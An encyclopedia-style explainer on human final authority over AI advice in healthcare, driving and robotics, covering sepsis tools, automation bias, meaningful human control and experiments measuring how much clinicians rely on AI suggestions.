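# Human final authority over AI advice in healthcare, driving and robotics

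## What does it mean for a person to have the final say over an AI's advice?

AI in safety-critical work usually operates alongside a person. A hospital program warns a doctor that a patient may be deteriorating, or suggests a dose. Software in a car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. A robot in a factory or operating theatre moves while an operator watches and can halt it. In each case, the person can accept, change or refuse what the system proposes or does, and is accountable for the result. Researchers began studying this arrangement with autopilots and automated process plants, long before machine learning, and they are still asking how much control the person in charge actually has.

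Under US aviation law, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the aircraft and is "the final authority" over its operation (Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, online as the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must report the deviation in writing if the regulator asks. The pilot therefore has both the power to decide and the duty to answer for the decision. Final authority over an AI system also combines power and responsibility. It is a person's formal right and duty to accept, change or refuse what the system proposes or does. A decision that departs from what the system recommended or was doing is an override.

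A person can hold that right and be unable to use it, for lack of time, information, skill or a control that works. Effective authority is the ability to change the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes much the same distinction within companies. In its model, a superior may always overrule a subordinate's proposal. She finds out which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. If she knows, she chooses. If only he knows, she accepts his proposal, because a project picked blindly would probably be worse. His proposal therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e, even though he has no formal authority.

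In Aghion and Tirole's model, a doctor can stand for the superior and an AI tool for the subordinate. If the tool has a suggestion for every patient (e = 1) and the doctor has time to work up one case in five independently (E = 0.2), the doctor follows the tool's suggestion in the other four. The analogy is loose, because the model's subordinate has his own interests and software does not, though its maker may. But the result does not depend on anybody being lazy. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, the superior's expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB, where B is the value of her own best project and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her gain therefore rises with E at the rate B(1 − eα). As the advice gets better and α approaches 1, she has less reason to investigate for herself. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency among the conditions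 that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common in emergency departments.

### Where the AI enters the decision

An advisory tool, or decision support system, alerts, ranks, classifies or recommends, and leaves the choice of action to a person. Other systems act on their own. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes both kinds by dividing the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system may do all of the analysis and none of the acting.

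| Role of the AI | When it enters | Function it mainly takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting | Before the doctor has thought of the condition | Acquiring and analysing information |
| Ranking the queue | Before the doctor has met the patient | Analysing information |
| Classifying | Once the doctor has a suspicion | Analysing information |
| Recommending one action | When the doctor is about to choose a treatment | Selecting an action |
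| Listing options | While the doctor is weighing treatments | Part of selecting an action |
| Drafting | When the plan has to go into writing | Part of selecting and of carrying out |
| Acting unless stopped | After the doctor has set a target | Selecting and carrying out |

A seventy-year-old woman who arrives at a hospital with a fever, a fast pulse and some confusion may have sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. Delay in treating it can be fatal. If an alerting tool scans her electronic record and flags her, the doctor still decides whether the flag is right, which tests to order and whether to treat. The tool only directs the doctor's attention, but that can be enough to change care. The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which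 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% under standard care.

The doctor's response to the alert is harder to evaluate. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five US hospitals, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. However, the study did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* objects that staff probably respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill and on better-staffed shifts, and that either factor could affect survival by itself.

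Suppose instead that the department's software orders the waiting room by predicted risk. Whoever sees the woman will choose her treatment freely, but if the software ranks her low, she may have waited for hours by then. Staff can reorder the list at any time, but someone would first have to notice her, and her low ranking gives them no reason to check on her.

In April 2024 the FDA (2024), the US regulator of medical devices, authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool that uses up to 22 values from a patient's record to place the patient in one of four risk categories. Doctors use it only after they suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, and it sends no alerts, as Fierce Biotech's *Prenosis nabs de novo nod for AI-powered sepsis risk tool* reported. Under the FDA's terms, doctors must not rely on the category alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis.

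What a doctor can conclude from the category depends on the doctor's earlier estimate of the chance of sepsis. The validation study, *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, gives each category a likelihood ratio, the factor by which that result multiplies the odds of sepsis. The ratios are 0.1 for low, 0.5 for medium, 2.1 for high and 8.3 for very high. If the doctor puts the woman's chance of sepsis at 30%, her odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. A "very high" result raises them to 3.6, which is a probability of 78%. If the doctor starts at 10%, the same result raises the probability to only 48%. So the doctor supplies the starting estimate and also decides how probable sepsis must be before treatment begins. However, the tool uses some of the same values that the doctor has seen, so a doctor who has already allowed for them in the starting estimate will count them twice.

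A recommending tool also names a treatment. For sepsis the main ones are intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and, later on, diuretics to remove surplus fluid. The best-known such system, the AI Clinician, learned from past intensive-care records, and the 2025 review *Transforming sepsis management* lists it as not deployed. If such a tool proposed a litre of fluid for the woman, the doctor could give it, give less or refuse, and doctors often rework such advice. The doctor is formally as free to choose as before, but in practice is now judging a proposed plan instead of making one.

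Lists of options leave more of that task with the doctor. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built several interfaces for sepsis treatment. In one of them, the doctor selects a plan and sees the predicted risk that the patient will need a second-line drug, and how often similar patients received that plan. The researchers interviewed six intensive-care teams and had 25 physicians think aloud over complex cases. Some pieces of information helped the physicians resolve contradictory signs, while others brought an alternative to mind. A record of whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice would miss most of these effects. A doctor choosing from a list also has to notice when the right treatment is not on it, which is a less visible part of the job.

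A drafting tool, typically a language model, writes the woman's admission note or prepares her orders for signature. The doctor is free to change every word. But a missing fact, such as that she has heart failure and tolerates fluid badly, is harder to notice than a wrong sentence because it isn't on the screen.

Finally, a machine can give the drug. A closed-loop vasopressor system measures blood pressure continuously and adjusts the infusion to keep the pressure within a range. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials with 215 patients. Blood pressure stayed within the target range for about 34 percentage points more of the time than when staff adjusted the drug by hand, but the pooled trials did not show a significant difference in major complications.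 Only one trial enrolled patients in septic shock, and it did not report time within the target range. Systems that manage several treatments at once are further from clinical use. *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy* (2026) reports a test in eight anaesthetised dogs. With a closed-loop system, the doctor chooses the target pressure instead of the doses, decides whether the woman is a suitable patient for the machine, and can switch it off.

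### Approving, supervising and the errors of each

A doctor is in the loop when nothing happens until the doctor approves it, as with a recommended dose or a drafted order, and on the loop when the system acts unless the doctor stops it. A queue of orders is a mixed case because it looks like advice, but each order takes effect unless somebody changes it.

A person on the loop can correct a system only if there is enough time to intervene. The 2026 review *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* reports that clinicians who adjust vasopressors by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond once blood pressure falls. That delay is a reason to automate the task, but it also suggests that the same clinicians may be slow to notice when a machine has begun to give the wrong dose.

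Approval can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output over other available evidence, even correct evidence against it. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, for example when a classifier labels the woman low-risk and the doctor sends her home because of the label, although her blood pressure is visibly dropping. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, for example when no alert appears and the doctor skips a blood test they would otherwise have done.

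How often a tool creates an opportunity for each error depends on its accuracy. The Epic Sepsis Model, an early alerting tool that many US hospitals installed, did badly in an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospitalisations. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Not every missed case or false alert leads to an error, since a doctor may well recognise sepsis unprompted or realise that an alert is false.

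Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. The FDA listed overreliance on the ImmunoScore among the device's risks to health. Reducing overreliance tends to increase underreliance, and vice versa. A doctor who dismissed every alert from the Epic model would be right 88 times in 100 but would also dismiss the 12 real warnings. So how often people agree with a system or override it is not enough to show whether they rely on it too much. Accepting advice that turns out to be wrong can also be reasonable if the source is nearly always right.

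### What automation leaves to people

Telling people to watch more closely may not solve these problems, as Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which includes stepping in when something goes wrong. So operators get the rare, hard cases and lose the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

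Bainbridge described several abilities that operators can lose when a process is automated. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, but one who has only monitored it for months may overshoot and make it oscillate. Operators also become worse at recalling knowledge they rarely use. Finally, they can lose their sense of what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system starts without it. Takeovers usually happen when the process is already going wrong, which is when the operator needs to be more skilled than average.

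Bainbridge also argued that people are poor at monitoring automated systems. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes a decision better and faster than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it is made, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

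Bainbridge's paper is a short argument from a handful of studies, and it does not apply equally to every role in the table. A doctor who receives sepsis alerts still examines and treats patients all day, so there is less reason to expect those skills to fade. A nurse whose machine adjusts the vasopressor is much closer to the operator Bainbridge describes. Her argument also fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which better advice gives the superior less reason to find things out for herself. In both accounts, a system that performs well can reduce the effective authority of the person above it while leaving that person's final authority unchanged.

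### Meaningful human control

The standard for what a person needs beyond a formal right to decide is usually called meaningful human control. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons. Diplomats and scholars then used it in the debate over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. Much later work builds on the philosophical account that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may be present and press the button without the information, the options or the mental capacity to do anything else. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

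Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Testing this means considering what the system would do if the circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A sepsis model could fail similarly if it had learned to detect a doctor's order for a blood culture rather than the patient's illness. It would score well on past records but be no use for a patient whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis.

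The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the collision-avoidance systems of modern aircraft, which pilots can override but defer to by default in a split-second emergency. A pilot who had the chance to check beforehand whether the cockpit would allow a proper response, but did not, may be to blame for a collision that nobody could have prevented in the final seconds. If the pilot had no such chance, responsibility may lie with people involved earlier, such as the designers.

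On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war satisfies both conditions, and is guilty. A machine can also be under control when nobody approves its individual actions. Some critics of autonomous weapons instead require a human decision shortly before each attack. Liu and Xu want something similar for high-risk civilian uses such as surgical robots, where they would limit AI to a supporting role and leave the final decision to people. On their view, a closed-loop vasopressor system would be hard to defend because no one approves the individual doses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept it if it tracked the right things and somebody understood it and answered for it. They acknowledge that whose reasons count, and how reliably a system must respond to them, depend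 on the setting and on moral judgements that their theory does not supply.

The tracing condition is still demanding, because the same person must both understand the system and feel responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The same could easily happen in a hospital. The company that makes a sepsis tool could know that it performs poorly in patients with weakened immune systems but consider treatment the doctor's responsibility, while the doctor accepts that responsibility without knowing about the weakness. However the law would treat such a case, nobody in it meets the condition, even if the doctor has personally approved every order.

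## How much of an AI-assisted decision is still the person's?

A doctor who has approved every order that a program drafted may have altered the treatment many times or not at all. The agreement fraction, which is how often the doctor's final decisions match the program's suggestions, is a poor measure of the program's influence because two competent judges often agree without consulting each other. Suppose a doctor and a tool each classify 90% of patients correctly as having sepsis or not, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of patients (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%) even if the doctor never looks at the tool.

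### What the person would have decided alone

The influence of advice is the difference between what a person decides with it and what the same person would have decided without it. Most experiments estimate the decision without advice by asking for an answer before showing the advice, then allowing a revision. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used a sequence like this.

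With a first answer on record, researchers can calculate the switch fraction: of the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, the share in which the person went over to the AI's answer. For answers on a continuous scale, the equivalent is the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice:

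weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

A doctor who estimates the risk of sepsis at 30%, reads an AI prediction of 70% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 10/40, or 0.25.

The other method is to compare people who see the advice with people who don't. If 60% of people without the advice disagree with the AI about a case, but only 45% of those who see it do, the advice has changed the minds of a quarter of the people who would otherwise have disagreed. This is an average, so it doesn't identify who changed their mind. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Beyond AI advice* to reanalyse ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, and the rest covered tasks such as spotting deepfakes.

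Neither method is perfect. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may make people defend that answer, or think harder than they otherwise would. In everyday work, the advice often comes first. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert may not have thought of sepsis yet and so has no first answer to record, which is why a comparison group suits alerting tools better.

Switching to the AI's answer can be an improvement or a mistake. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so researchers can measure how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right and how often they adopt it when it is wrong. Older studies often scored only the final answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that under that scoring, a doctor who misses a case of sepsis and then sees the AI miss it too would count as overreliant, even though the advice didn't change the doctor's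 answer. The newer measures leave out cases where the two already agreed.

In the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates imply that the advice changed roughly one answer in ten, although the final answers matched the AI's about three quarters of the time.

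### Measuring the person's share

Outside experiments, people seldom write down a first answer, but a log often exists of what the system showed and what the person then did. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a measure called causal responsibility that can be calculated from such a log. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the person rather than the system. "Outcome" here means the action finally taken, such as treating or not treating a patient, not whether the patient recovers.

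The measure uses entropy, the mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If a person acts with probability p and otherwise does nothing, the entropy of that choice is

H(X) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and its unit is the bit. A choice that goes either way equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0, because an observer could predict it perfectly. Someone who acts in 10% of cases is fairly predictable, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about the person's action X that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the system's classification Y. Causal responsibility is the ratio of the two:

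Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

It is 0 if the classification allows the observer to predict the action every time, and 1 if it is no help at all.

Suppose an AI flags 10% of patients, and a doctor treats 95% of the flagged patients and 1% of the others. The doctor treats 10.4% of patients overall, so the entropy of the treatment choice, H(X), is 0.48 bits. The entropy is 0.29 bits among flagged patients and 0.08 among the others. Weighting these by 10% and 90% gives an H(X|Y) of 0.10 bits, and dividing by H(X) gives a causal responsibility of about 0.21. A colleague who treats 60% of flagged patients and 5% of the others treats almost the same share overall (10.5%), but has an H(X|Y) of 0.35 bits and a causal responsibility of about 0.73. The two doctors are much closer on the agreement fraction, since they agree with the AI on 98.6% and 91.5% of patients.

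### Why a better system leaves less to the person

A low share does not necessarily mean that the person is careless. Douer and Meyer explain why using signal detection theory, which describes how an observer separates signals, such as patients with sepsis, from noise, such as patients who only appear to have it. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the observer can tell the two apart, measured as the distance between the average signal and the average noise in standard deviations. The threshold is how much evidence the observer requires before calling something a signal. Two doctors with the same sensitivity to sepsis may have different thresholds, so one treats on a slight suspicion while the other waits for more evidence.

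The best threshold depends on how common signals are and on what mistakes cost. A rational observer calls something a signal when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a signal as from noise, where

β = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)) / (V(hit) − V(miss))]

P is the probability of a signal, and each V is the value of an outcome. An alarm from a reliable system raises P, which lowers the threshold β, so the person needs less evidence of their own to act. If there is no alarm, P falls and the person needs more. A more reliable system moves these two thresholds further apart, so the person's own evidence is less often strong enough to overturn the system's classification.

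Douer and Meyer applied this to an autonomous weapon that classifies possible targets. The operator has an independent source of evidence and can override any classification. When the weapon's sensitivity was more than double the operator's, the causal responsibility of a perfectly rational operator fell below 20%, and at more than triple it was close to zero. When their sensitivities were equal, the operator's share was 40–60% if both were high and 60–80% if both were low. These figures assume that the operator and the designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is.

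This operator has both final and effective authority, since every override works, but has no good reason to override. In the model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless stopped, because the operator has the same information either way. However, this is true only because the model leaves out time, and a person on the loop, who has to stop the weapon before it fires, may not have enough time to decide.

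### Testing the model on students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared these predictions with the behaviour of students at Tel Aviv University. In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle that stood for an item and a red or green light from a classification system, then accepted or rejected the item. Defective items, which made up 40% of the total, had taller rectangles on average, but their heights overlapped with those of good items. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

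Half the students had rectangles that were easy to tell apart (d′ = 2.3), and half had rectangles that were hard to tell apart (d′ = 1). Each student did 100 trials with a strong system (d′ = 2.3) and 100 with a weak one (d′ = 1). Without a system, the best β was (0.6/0.4) × (2/3) = 1. The strong system's red light was right 82% of the time and its green light 91%, so a red light lowered the best β to about 0.14 and a green light raised it to about 7. A student with hard rectangles should therefore accept an item after a red light only if its rectangle is exceptionally short, and reject one after a green light only if its rectangle is exceptionally tall. That student should overrule about 2% of red lights and 1% of green ones, which gives a causal responsibility of 12%.

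| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

Weaker students with the strong system kept almost half of the decision for themselves, far more than predicted, and did worse as a result. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the lights and ignore the rectangles. Douer and Meyer attribute the students' large share to overestimating their own ability.

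In the second experiment, 30 other students all had hard rectangles and used two systems, each with a d′ of 2.3. One system's threshold suited the students' payoffs. The other's was so low that it showed a red light for 80% of items, only about half of which were defective. The model predicts that people will rely much less on the second system, even though it is just as sensitive. Measured responsibility with that system was 85%, against a prediction of 73%. With the matching system it was 43%, against a prediction of 12%, which repeats the result of the first experiment. Doctors might similarly make much more of the decision themselves when a sepsis tool hardly ever misses a case but raises many false alarms.

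Across the six conditions of the two experiments, predicted and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98, which is impressive for such a simple model. But the largest errors came when a weak judge worked with a strong system that shared their priorities. A person who supervises an AI that is much better at the task than they are is in the same situation.

Students judging rectangles for small rewards differ greatly from clinicians, but Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance in their ten datasets. They applied signal detection differently, treating correct advice as the signal, so that following right advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. The hit rate of 34% and false-alarm rate of 20% correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4, with a threshold that favours rejecting advice. On average, people could barely tell good advice from bad and mostly kept their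 own answer.

### What the measure misses

Causal responsibility is risky to use as proof of human control because, like the agreement fraction, it is calculated only from the system's output and the person's action. A person who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum, because the system's classification doesn't help to predict the coin. Any variation in the person's actions that the system's output doesn't explain counts towards the score, whether it comes from expertise, tiredness or a mistaken click. A specialist who examines every patient without looking at the AI, but always reaches the same conclusion, scores 0, the same as someone who copies the AI's answer.

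*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead uses an explicit causal model of how the decision is made, and assesses an action by comparing it with an alternative. An investigator with such a model could work out whether the specialist would have decided differently if the AI had given another answer. But someone has to supply the model, and a log of past decisions may not be enough to build one.

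A low score may also be appropriate. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an Israeli dairy where an operator presses a button to flush a milk tank with detergent after a sensor reports that the tank is empty. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels. The operator can check the tank first, but that takes 15 minutes and, if the tank is empty, costs about 750 shekels in lost production.

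The operators estimated that they could correctly remember whether a tank was full about nine times in ten. But 99.975% of the alarms are true, so when an alarm sounds, there is a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty even if the operator believes it is full. Checking the tank in that situation costs an average of 748 shekels and flushing it only 11, so the best policy is always to obey the alarm. An operator who follows this policy has a causal responsibility of zero. But when the researchers described a case in which the operator had flushed a full tank, the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer all held the operator fully responsible. Only five employees gave ratings, so this illustrates how blame can differ from causal contribution but doesn't show how often it does.

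The managers also had some basis for their view. In the scenario, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier but was away from the control room, and a tank normally lasts about four hours. Somebody who knew this had good reason to doubt that particular alarm. The figure of zero is an average over all alarms, so it can't be used alone to judge what the operator should have done about one of them. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later developed three measures for assessing past events, two of which apply to a single interaction.

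Finally, the original model assumes conditions are stable. A doctor might often overrule a new tool in January but seldom do so by June, which would move the value from 0.73 to 0.21 in the earlier example. A figure calculated over all six months would describe neither month. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating at intervals to see whether the value settles.

### When people use the same tool every day

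Changing habits also complicate trials of AI assistance. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. They define four effects, each by comparing people with different histories at the same point in time.

Six months into a hypothetical trial of a diagnostic tool, doctors who have never had the tool diagnose 80% of patients correctly, and those using it for the first time diagnose 88% correctly. Doctors who have used it throughout are correct for 84% of patients, and those who used it until today but must now work without it are correct for 77%.

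| Effect | Comparison | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the tool, against never | +4 points |
| Immediate | First use today, against never | +8 points |
| Habituation | Always had the tool, against first use today | −4 points |
| Skilling | Lost the tool today, against never | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. A trial that reported only the 4-point gain would not show that half of the initial benefit had disappeared. It would also not show the negative skilling effect, which Wang and Baiocchi define as deskilling.

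The signs of the effects also help show what to do. If a tool does harm at first but people improve with practice, they probably need training before they use it on real patients. The pattern in the example is harder to interpret, because doctors may have begun either to accept everything the tool recommends or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which.

A proposed "stepped double wedge" trial would estimate all four effects. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to four groups. One group has the tool throughout, one never has it, one starts using it at staggered dates, and one loses it at staggered dates. At any time, the trial then includes doctors with each of the histories that the comparisons require.

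A common alternative is to decide at random, patient by patient, whether the doctor sees the advice. This seems efficient because each doctor supplies both aided and unaided decisions. But these doctors have the tool only part of the time, so their aided decisions do not show how a full-time user would behave. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for several patterns of behaviour, including one in which people increasingly agree with the tool as they get used to it. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, and long-term users agree with it 20 percentage points more often than new users do, whether or not it is right. In a long trial that shows the advice for half of the patients, the estimated benefit will be about 6 percentage points too low. Growing automation bias improves accuracy here because the tool is usually right.

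The double wedge avoids this error but needs many participants. In simulations of the same pattern, its estimate of the average global effect became the more accurate of the two only with about 175 decision-makers when habit had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when it had a weak one. Few hospitals could enrol that many doctors. The method assumes that doctors do not influence one another, which is doubtful on a shared ward. It also assumes that the tool gives a single recommendation and does not change during the trial, whereas language models write free text that depends on the user's prompts and may adapt to that user over time. Wang and Baiocchi leave open how to define these effects when the person and the tool are both changing.

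## Why do people follow advice that is wrong?

In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people adopted the AI's answer in 20% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong. To find out why, researchers often plant errors in the advice so that they know which suggestions people should reject. Many of these studies involve doctors who read images or written cases.

### Experiments with planted errors

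In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard measure of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the researchers had chosen, but the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

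These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so the gap includes any help the radiologists got from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors from the summer of 2025. All were registered in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half of the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

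Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with altered advice. If these averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group with altered advice scored only about 62% on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include physicians who never saw the errors.

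The course evidently did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show whether it did because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison. Members of the same team have since tested warning cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

A doctor who misses an error in one case might still learn from experience that a tool is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. The physicians treated an invented disease with an invented drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately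 learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels had no effect on recovery. In Experiment 1, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In Experiment 2, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

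| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Physicians' rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In Experiment 1, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. They treated "high sensitivity" patients more often, so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, against about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. To discover the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in both groups. The average rating of 51 for the "low sensitivity" group looks accurate, but it is also close to the middle of the scale. In Experiment 2, physicians left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered anyway, yet physicians rated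 the drug at 47 for this group.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable interpretation, that it was reasonable for the physicians to defer to the AI at first because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them the AI was unproven. However, this explains their treatment choices better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

The problem may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. Sánchez also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), who gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

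### Anchoring on a suggestion

Anchoring is the tendency for a number or suggestion to pull a person's own judgement towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. This was a working AI that was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers calculated each expert's reliance on it as

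reliance = |final estimate − first estimate| / (|final estimate − first estimate| + |final estimate − AI's prediction|)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw a prediction of 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance of 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. The average reliance was 0.51. This measure doesn't account for direction, and an expert who moved away from the prediction would also get a positive score, so Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression. In it, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions 0.44.

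Anchoring may not account for all of that 0.44. People who estimate the same image twice seldom give the same number, and the second estimate and the AI's prediction both depend on how many tumour cells there are. The second estimates would therefore tend towards the AI's predictions to some extent even if nobody had seen those predictions. A group that repeated the task without the AI could have shown the size of this effect, but all 28 experts had the AI's predictions.

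With no time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they used the AI. But the AI was less helpful for judging whether a sample contained the 25% of tumour cells needed for a common type of DNA sequencing, a judgement that affects treatment. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts moved to the AI's side of this threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates.

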